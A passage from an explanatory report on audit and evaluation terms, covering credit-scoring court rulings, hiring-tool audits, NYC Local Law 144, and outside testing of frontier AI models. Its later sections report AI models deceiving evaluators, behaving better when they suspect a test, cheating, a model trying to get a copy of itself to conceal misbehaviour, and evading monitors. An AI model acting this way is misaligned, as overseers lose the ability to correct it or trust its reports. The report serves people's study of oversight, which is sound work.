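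The court in Nuremberg also doubted that a refusal is significant if the person can get the same service elsewhere, even on much worse terms. By that test, the Austrian customer might have had no right to an explanation.

On secrecy, the court concluded that disclosing the algorithm would harm the agency far more than it would help the man. It reasoned that he could not check his score even with the formula, because he would not know which data the agency had entered. This is hard to reconcile with its finding, a few lines earlier, that the agency had already told him which data it stored and considered. As far as their reasons show, the courts weighed the secret without seeing it. In its reasons on access, the court does not mention examining the algorithm, and the lower court took no evidence, according to its judgment, LG Nürnberg-Fürth's *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt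 keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar* (2025).

The man received more than the 2014 ruling would have required. The agency had rated his payment defaults as an above-average risk and his use of credit as a clearly below-average one, and the appeal court considered this sufficient. This explanation might even meet much of the Austrian authority's order, depending on how precisely an agency must state each factor's influence. The two countries differ more over who gets an explanation than over what it contains.

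Not all German courts agree with the Nuremberg court. The lower court's judgment cites a 2024 Leipzig ruling that treats producing scores as an automated decision, regardless of how each bank used them. But *Rechtmäßigkeit automatisierter Bonitätsscoreerstellung* (2025), another German ruling, requires the person scored to prove the score's influence, as the Nuremberg court does.

### Proposals to change the rules

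On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the changes, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The Austrian energy supplier would no longer need to argue that no staff could check 10,000 applications a month. The customer could still ask for the logic behind the decision, because the proposal leaves Article 15(1)(h) in place.

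A second change would let companies refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Uber and Ola argued unsuccessfully that their drivers were abusing the right by also gathering evidence for a labour dispute. Companies would probably try that argument again. The Austrian authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, objected in its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that the package went well beyond technical adjustments, and predicted at least two to three years of negotiations. On that estimate, the changes could not become law before late 2027.

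The EU's new consumer credit directive adds to this right for loans. Since 20 November 2026, national rules under the directive have entitled borrowers to ask a lender for a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic. A lender that buys its scores will have to get enough information from the agency to answer, and the CJEU found that banks generally did not have that information.

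## Hiring tools: audits paid for by the company audited

A company that sells hiring software can hire an auditor of its choice under a private contract, agree with her on the question and negotiate what she may publish. She may get source code that would take years to obtain through a court, but the company can steer her towards its least controversial product. In 2020 two vendors, pymetrics and HireVue, commissioned audits on very different terms. New York City has since required employers to publish a yearly audit of some hiring tools.

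### The pymetrics audit

Pymetrics screened job applicants with twelve computer games. A client's best employees played them, a model learned how their play differed from other people's, and pymetrics recommended applicants who played in a similar way. It promised that every model it released complied with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators use to spot possible discrimination. The rule relies on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is

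0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

Regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a tool disadvantages a group.

Researchers from Northeastern University checked the company's promise in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe five questions and what they found:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
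| Do the models use race or sex as inputs? | No, and they use no obvious stand-ins such as postcodes |
| Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying doctored data? | The auditors tried and failed, because every route through the code led to the test |
| Could an employee release an untested model? | The software did not prevent it, but staff had to complete a checklist of over 100 questions and have a colleague review the work |
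| Could the way pymetrics fills in missing data hide bias? | Some groups had more gaps than others, but the model still passed when the auditors filled the gaps in other ways |

An outsider with black-box access could not have answered the fourth question, because the safeguard was an office procedure.

Pymetrics gave the auditors eight "notebooks", files that combine code with its results. One was a blank template, six came from recent projects, and the last came with the data used to build and test a client's model. The auditors kept their planned tests secret from the company. At the end, they watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the code they had read was the code pymetrics used. They still had to assume good faith, because pymetrics had picked the sample notebooks itself, five of them at random.

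### What the pymetrics contract allowed

The team posted the contract, the budget and the lead auditor's non-compete agreement on Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* page. Under the contract, the university received $104,465 in three instalments. The last instalment was due within 30 days of the project's end, and the final report was due within 60 days. The auditors say they had received all the money before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not make payment depend on a good result. They had considered working unpaid, but feared that this would restrict future audits to people who could afford to do the same.

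Pymetrics could read a draft 30 days before publication, ask the auditors to remove proprietary information, and have its fixes noted alongside any negative findings, but it could not edit anything else. According to a notice in the report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the section on model training was removed at pymetrics' request. The notice refers readers to the 2021 conference paper for a version without the proprietary information. Four of that paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, although according to a footnote they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

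Other terms protected the company's secrets. The auditors could run the code only on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided, and they had to delete its data within 24 hours of the project's end. Their duty of confidentiality expired three years after the contract began.

### How narrow it was

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to stated limits, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the case as accountability done well. But the auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. A tool can satisfy the rule for race and sex separately but fail it for a combination of the two. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white women and Black men but 30% of white men and Black women, with equal numbers applying from each group. It selects 40% of each sex and 40% of each race, so both ratios are 1, but Black women are selected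 at 0.6 times the rate of the most successful groups.

The auditors also did not examine whether the games identify good workers. Christo Wilson, who led the audit, said in HR Brew's *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) that he did not feel qualified to judge this because he is not a cognitive scientist. The four-fifths test does not measure it either, since a tool that chose applicants by lottery would normally pass. Some researchers object more generally that developers decide in advance what such audits will cover and usually confine them to statistical bias against legally protected groups. In the HR Brew article, Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity runs a course for AI auditors, called the pymetrics and HireVue reports "a consulting gig" because no independent standard governed them.

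The criticism of the scope is fair, but readers can make it only because the auditors listed what they had left out.

### The HireVue audit

HireVue's software scored recorded video interviews and games. In April and May 2020, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audited one use of the software, ready-made assessments for students and other early-career applicants. ORCAA read documents and interviewed HireVue's staff, a client and groups that represent candidates. It then listed its concerns and worked with HireVue to plan fixes. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data.

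This method still found a problem. The software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers automatically, which closed the gap. However, ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) records that ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances about its fixes without checking them.

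ORCAA wrote that its review was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue’s use of algorithms". The review did not cover custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as sales or job performance, and the use ORCAA studied was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business.

In a press release the following January, HireVue (2021) called the same case "representative" and quoted ORCAA as finding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had written "The assessments", meaning those it had audited, so HireVue's bracketed substitution extended the finding to all the company's assessments. The next sentence of the release did mention early-career candidates. HireVue also announced that it had removed facial analysis from new assessments, a change that began before the audit.

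According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, anyone who wanted to compare the release with the eight-page report first had to accept a legal agreement. Engler (2021), in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit but said he could not quote the passages that would prove it because he had agreed not to share the document in any way. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

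HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied mischaracterising the results. The company argued that it had made the report public and that its release specified the scenario. Neither point explains why HireVue called the case representative when the auditor had warned that it might not be.

It is also unclear from HireVue's and ORCAA's accounts who narrowed the audit. HireVue told The Markup that it was open to any type of audit and had not limited the auditors' access, and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case. Engler believed that ORCAA had proposed something broader. In its report, ORCAA wrote only that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case.

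### Which terms made the difference

| Term | pymetrics | HireVue |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Five questions and a list of exclusions | One use case; the report lists exclusions that the press release omits |
| Material | Code, internal documents and one full set of project data | Documents, interviews and the company's own analyses |
| Payment | Public amount and schedule, due before the report | Not stated in the report |
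| Changes to the text | Removal of secrets only, with a notice where text is missing | Not stated in the report |
| Readers | Free to read and quote | In January 2021, had to agree not to share the report |

Readers can judge an audit if the contract lets the auditor publish her questions, what she excluded and a list of the material she saw, and if she marks every deletion in the report. Her payment also needs to be guaranteed before the company knows the result. These terms keep readers from mistaking a narrow audit for a broad one, though they don't broaden the audit itself.

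A narrow audit can be mistaken for a general endorsement if the company may quote one favourable sentence, readers may not quote the rest, and the auditor cannot correct the company in public. Northeastern's contract guarded against this by allowing Pymetrics to share the final report only whole and unedited. Pymetrics also needed permission to use the university's name in publicity, except in an initial press release about the project. Contracts with AI evaluators also have to set terms for payment and publication.

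Funding may also have affected how thorough the two audits were. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* notes that academics with other sources of income did the more thorough audit, while a firm that depended on its clients did the less thorough one. Two cases cannot establish the cause, especially since ORCAA's method was designed to rely on interviews.

### Why companies keep audits narrow

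Pymetrics excluded combinations of race and sex because US employment regulators did not recognise them as separate protected groups. The company feared that choosing a less accurate model to meet a stricter standard than the regulations required could create grounds for a lawsuit. HireVue said it limited its audit to a single use case because this allowed "concrete discussions about the system".

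Trade secrets explain less than one might expect. The Northeastern team read pymetrics' code in confidence, and the company needed only one section cut from the report. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the audit firm Parity, told VentureBeat that making companies, particularly start-ups, share all their data and models would be unfair. But she told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review her findings before publication.

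Companies also fear what an auditor might find. O'Neil said she loses work most often because lawyers worry that an audit will uncover a problem their client cannot fix and can no longer plausibly deny knowing about. Engler gives the example of Amazon, which scrapped an experimental hiring tool after finding that it was biased against women. People remember the sexist algorithm but forget that Amazon discovered the bias itself, and Engler suggests that the company's reputation might have been no worse if it had never looked. Better contract terms do not remove this incentive to avoid audits, which is an argument for making audits compulsory.

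### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed such a law, Local Law 144, in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and notify candidates. The summary gives impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two, so it would reveal the problem in the four-group example above.

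But the law sets no minimum ratio, as *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 can publish the number and keep using the tool, although the employer may still face a discrimination claim. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. The auditor may leave out some historical data if she discloses the choice.

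A good ratio can also be misleading. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, then 5% of the women and 15% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.33.

Missing data can have a similar effect. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.9, and rejects another 300 people who did not state their sex. If all 300 were women, the true ratio would be 0.69. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for such gaps, they found that many of the audited tools could violate the four-fifths rule.

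Employers may share an audit if it includes their data. Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* reports that HireVue and Harver, which had taken over pymetrics, chose to commission audits themselves. A shared audit saves work because a change to a vendor's algorithm affects every client, but its averages can hide an employer with a poor ratio. One HireVue summary, DCI Consulting's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2024), pools applicants to several employers across the country.

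Vendors can still present such results as a general endorsement. Harver describes a later audit of the pymetrics assessments, by BABL AI, as "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". The results Harver summarises cover only sex, race and their combinations, not age or disability.

### Who published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 386 impact ratios in those reports, 96% were above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have published nothing.

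Gerchick and colleagues spent over a year searching and collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. New York City keeps no public collection of the audits. Some employers and auditors replaced old audits when they posted new ones, and one report disappeared before the researchers could verify its data.

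The law covers a tool only if it plays a predominant role in the decision, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. An employer can decide that its managers play that role and publish nothing, and an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is right. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* describes state bills that would close this gap and let applicants sue employers and vendors.

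New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, which mishandled 75% of them, according to N'dure.

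The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements. The department had the most trouble detecting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduces. In those cases, applicants often did not know a tool had screened them, so they had no reason to complain.

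## Frontier AI evaluations: what the confidentiality contracts say

Developers of frontier AI models choose who examines their products and settle the terms by private contract, much as the hiring vendors did. These outside evaluators test a model or review its developer's safety claims. To test a model before its release, an evaluator usually has to sign an NDA and let the developer review her report. In November 2025 OpenAI published contract excerpts that show some of what its evaluators may tell the public, and when.

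### How the arrangement developed

Between 2023 and 2025, testing before release settled into a routine:

1. The developer invites an evaluator shortly before it launches a model.
2. She signs an NDA and gets access to an early version through an API, a connection that lets her software query the model on the developer's servers.
3. She runs her own tests and sends the developer her results.
4. The developer summarises them in its system card, the safety document that it publishes with the model.
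5. She may publish her own report once the developer has reviewed it.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) dates the company's external testing programme to the launch of GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, lists its evaluations from March 2023 onwards in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* and marks those it did in partnership with a developer. It tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025 without any company's involvement, since anyone could download their weights. It needed the developer's consent to test a closed model before launch.

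Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them internally. Developers also funded some of the outside evaluators.

### The clauses OpenAI published

The excerpts come from at least two agreements. One calls the evaluator a "Supplier" and another a "Researcher", and OpenAI did not identify who signed each one.

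The supplier agreement lets an evaluator use her work for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial and reveals no confidential information without permission. She must also submit it "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". The clause does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. Pymetrics, by contrast, could only ask its auditors to remove proprietary information.

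**Unreleased models.** OpenAI's confidential information includes its non-public models, their outputs and anything the evaluator discovers by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date. The definition covers individual versions and snapshots, so results from an early version that is never released stay confidential even after the model launches.

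A separate clause makes all the work the evaluator produces under the contract confidential, along with whatever she learns about OpenAI's business and technology, so she needs approval to disclose even a reassuring result.

The contract's terms are confidential too, so an OpenAI supplier cannot disclose them unless OpenAI agrees. Northeastern University, by contrast, could post its contract with pymetrics online. The excerpts show only some of the terms, because OpenAI has not published a whole contract.

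Under the researcher agreement, the duty of confidence ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except that trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. The excerpt does not provide a way to settle which information qualifies, and the American definition of a trade secret is broad enough to cover test results. An evaluator who relied on the two-year limit would therefore risk a lawsuit over whether the information was a trade secret.

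**Released models.** The researcher agreement lets an evaluator publish noncommercial research on a generally available version of a model without approval. This permission expressly excludes results from other versions.

The researcher agreement also permits disclosures that a law or court requires, if the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part. None of the excerpts permits the evaluator to volunteer a warning to a regulator or the public, though the full contracts may contain such an exception. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but they may not cover a warning about a model's dangerous ability, because such an ability is not necessarily illegal.

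### A dangerous ability found a week before launch

Suppose an evaluator is testing a "helpful-only" version of a model a week before launch. This version answers harmful requests because the developer has not trained it to refuse them. She finds that it can guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure that used to require an expert. The launch version refuses the same requests.

She can tell OpenAI at once, and OpenAI can delay the launch, strengthen the safeguards or go ahead. She cannot tell a journalist or another developer. She cannot tell a government agency either, unless OpenAI agrees or the law provides a way. Her position after launch depends on which agreement she signed and which version she tested:

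| What she wants to publish | Supplier agreement | Researcher agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The helpful-only result, before launch | Needs written approval | Needs written approval |
| The same result, after launch | Still needs approval, since that version is not public | Needs approval for two years, or longer if it is a trade secret |
| A result from the public version, from her own tests after launch | Probably free, if the work is not part of the contract | Free, in noncommercial research |

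OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, a similar description of its practice. It said evaluators may publish without approval if they test the released model independently, but need permission to publish results from before its release.

This freedom may not help her. If the safeguards hold, her new tests will show only that the model refuses requests, not what it could do for someone who got around the safeguards. She could publish her finding only if she got around them herself. If OpenAI rejected her original report, she probably could not reveal that either, because the rejection would be information about OpenAI's business.

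### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI says it reviews reports to protect confidential information and check facts. It also argues that NDAs allow it to share material it would not otherwise share, such as helpful-only models and reasoning traces (the notes a model writes while it works through a task).

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 supports the second argument. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also revealed many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An ordinary customer could not have obtained the raw reasoning or the answers. METR redacted some material from its report, but Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that the redactions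 did not affect its conclusions or tone.

These reasons justify letting a developer remove secrets and point out mistakes, but not letting it block a whole report. OpenAI names three reports that it approved, by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular, but this list cannot show whether it refused others. METR (2026) noted in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, although communications staff are not an obvious choice to check a report for trade secrets.

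OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators and says payment never depends on the results. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it listed METR and the American and British government institutes as having no financial ties to it. It did not list Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular, though it said they had no part in its governance.

### Other developers' terms

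The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in 2025, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table also includes the time allowed for testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as reported in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
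| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An early snapshot | A week or less | By evaluators after company review and possible redaction; Anthropic also wrote a summary |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only version | Two to three weeks | With approval for results from before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Safety filters switched off | Three to five weeks | Google wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only version | More than five weeks | By evaluators after company review and possible redaction |
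| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only version | Not stated | By evaluators without approval after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No outside testing mentioned | – | – |

xAI reported the longest testing period but did not name its evaluators, so readers could not ask them about it. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported the most liberal publication terms, but its evaluator was an academy under China's industry ministry that tested for "general safety issues".

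The survey also asked whether developers logged evaluators' queries. A developer that stores these queries could train its next model on them, and that model would then do well on the test without being safer. Google, xAI and Z.ai said they did not log the queries, Anthropic used settings that prevented storage, and OpenAI offered to prevent storage on request where feasible. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne discuss the need to protect both developers' and evaluators' secrets in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025).

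By July 2026, the terms had changed less than the list of evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google now named three evaluators but kept the final say over what it published about their findings. Meta reported outside tests by several firms but didn't specify who could publish the findings. Z.ai reported no outside tests for its latest model. OpenAI still completed its outside tests after staff across the company had begun using the model, too late to catch dangers that arise inside the company. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) records that four developers let METR publish one broader report that year without needing their approval.

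Evaluation reports often omit these terms. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most reports left out conflicts of interest and the type of access the evaluators had. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports describe the claim, the system tested, the budget and the checks on validity. Its list does not include who had to approve the report's text.

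### What each level of access can show

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and four colleagues, separates access to the model from information about it and time to test it. The paper combines these into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, including to helpful-only versions; raw reasoning; filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, safeguards, brief statements about internal results | At least 20 working days | Whether the model has obvious weaknesses |
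| 2 | Also further training on chosen data, and the probabilities of outputs | Also internal test methods and the settings used when the model runs | At least 20 working days | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how well its safeguards resist attack |
| 3 | Also the model's internal calculations, and direct access to its filters | Also full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | Whether the model hides abilities or behaviour, and whether the company's own results hold up |

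The paper describes level 1 as suitable for a minor update, level 2 for a significant jump in ability, and level 3 for when the release decision depends on the result.

The output probabilities at level 2 matter most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model begins a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times will see no such answer with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Yet a million people asking the same question would get it about 100 times. If she can see probabilities, she can calculate the risk from one run. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the answer opens with three tokens that have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the result is

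0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. She has measured only one wording, though, and the model may be able to express the same answer in many others.

If a little further training makes a model give answers that it used to refuse, the model already had the ability to give them. An evaluator who only sends queries may mistake the refusal for a lack of ability.

Extra time or documents do not fully replace access to the model. An evaluator with every document may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, if she can only send queries. Full access is also of little use to an evaluator who has only three days. In the 2025 table above, Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators less than the four working weeks that even level 1 requires. The four-week period comes from the EU's Code of Practice.

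Developers have at times offered parts of level 2 access, including training on outside data. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final version, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning, all through an API, which is roughly level 1 access.

### The case for white-box access

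Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than black-box access. One reason they gave was that query-only methods had proved unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The results of such tests also depend on how cleverly the tester writes the queries.

A newer reason is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the model o3 in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). The researchers edited o3's reasoning as it worked. Its rate of covert, deceptive actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which it considered that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. So a black-box test may make a model look better behaved than it will be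 in use.

An evaluator who can read the model's reasoning can at least spot the problem. In one of Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5, the model had a reason to underperform but still answered correctly, which would have reassured anyone who saw only the answers. OpenAI reports that in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test.

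However, models do not always write down their suspicions that they are being tested. Anthropic examined the internal calculations of its model Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness of testing in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* adds that competition may push developers towards designs without readable reasoning, and evaluators would then lose the written evidence too.

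Apollo Research asks for three things:

- Evaluators should get, at a minimum, raw reasoning, the ability to train the model further, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's internal calculations.
- If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of testing, its evaluators should be able to do the same.
- Outside evaluators should get whatever kinds of access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer shows that they do not need it.

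Apollo would benefit from all of these. Its o3 experiment also required editing the model's reasoning, not reading its internal calculations, so it supports only part of the first request. The third request is the most persuasive, because a developer that relies on an internal test in its system card has already built the tools for it, and outsiders cannot check the result without them.

### The developers' security objections

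The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, sets out their position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It wants evaluators to receive "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and model weights, and to show that they can handle sensitive material before they get any. It warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help an attacker defeat them, and that repeating a developer's tests exactly may be impossible if that would reveal proprietary techniques. The Forum also says that few organisations can do these assessments rigorously and securely.

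Some of these risks are real. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that access to its internal calculations makes the model easier to copy. Evaluators who work for several developers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, offers a matrix for matching kinds of access to such risks.

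An evaluator can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the weights. She can study the model's internal calculations through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on the developer's premises with a temporary account that records what she does. Both options take staff time, which may be a more serious obstacle than the risk of theft when a launch is a week away.

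Another weakness of the minimum information rule is that the developer decides what is necessary, and the evaluator may not know what to ask for until she has seen it. Martell Chubbs faced the same difficulty when a California court required him to show why he needed code he had never read. Security objections concern who may see the material and how, so they give a developer no reason to block a conclusion that reveals none of it.

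### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a full and candid report achieves little if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for public evidence that developers had responded to evaluations. It covered 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard, and 179 met the paper's criteria for significant risk.

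The study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The study documented some government policy response to 40 of the 211 findings, and only one involved binding action.

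The 86% may include cases where a developer fixed a weakness quietly, or fixed it before launch and never mentioned who found it, because the study would count both as no response. The sample also leaves out findings that never became public, including any that a developer declined to approve. Casper has argued for deeper access since 2024, so he is not a neutral observer, but companies could easily prove him wrong by publishing what they changed.

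Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and asked outside experts to review the method. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments. It also published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

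## Evaluators inside AI companies: access and redaction in 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access close to that of an employee. Until the autumn of 2026, evaluators of frontier models usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its launch. Anthropic and OpenAI then agreed to admit small teams of embedded evaluators. These teams can see far more than earlier evaluators could, so each company has more to keep out of the teams' reports. In November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic after the company had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

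### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

A model can do harm inside the company that develops it long before the public gets it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples: a model that starts running copies of itself without permission, and one that corrupts the training of its successor. Other dangers depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. An evaluator who receives only the finished model can examine neither its earlier behavior nor these procedures. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

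METR had run into the same limit in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these, since the company's monitoring would probably also catch something worse. But if the next model behaved better, it might only have learned to avoid the monitors. METR wrote that testing before launch could not rule this out, because ruling it out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

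METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's reviewers would check METR's post for confidential material and leave its conclusions about risk alone, and METR reported that they had done so. But the contract gave OpenAI the right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

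### From promises to contracts

In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trained them. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow AI development, and cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

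OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching promise on 12 September. Both companies also promised freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

On 22 September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One added the condition that the company should have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Such a delay is easy to defend when a finding describes a flaw in a safeguard that an attacker could use, but harder when the finding is that the company broke a promise, because nobody can exploit that.

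Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would carry their secrets to rivals. Precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. A third person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

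Linwei Ding's thefts from Google show that the fear of leaks is reasonable, but that fear does not explain why a company would want control over an evaluator's conclusions. Reuters also mentions that both companies may soon go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, which gives them another reason to care about what an evaluator writes.

METR already had its own rules against leaks. It explained in February that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

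The terms became public over the next five weeks. On 14 October METR published its approach to risk assessments, which includes a right to tell readers about redactions. The next day Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. It said it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR and two organisations new to this work, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under a White House accord that AI companies had signed.

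### The terms compared

METR's team at Anthropic and two of the teams at OpenAI work under these conditions:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
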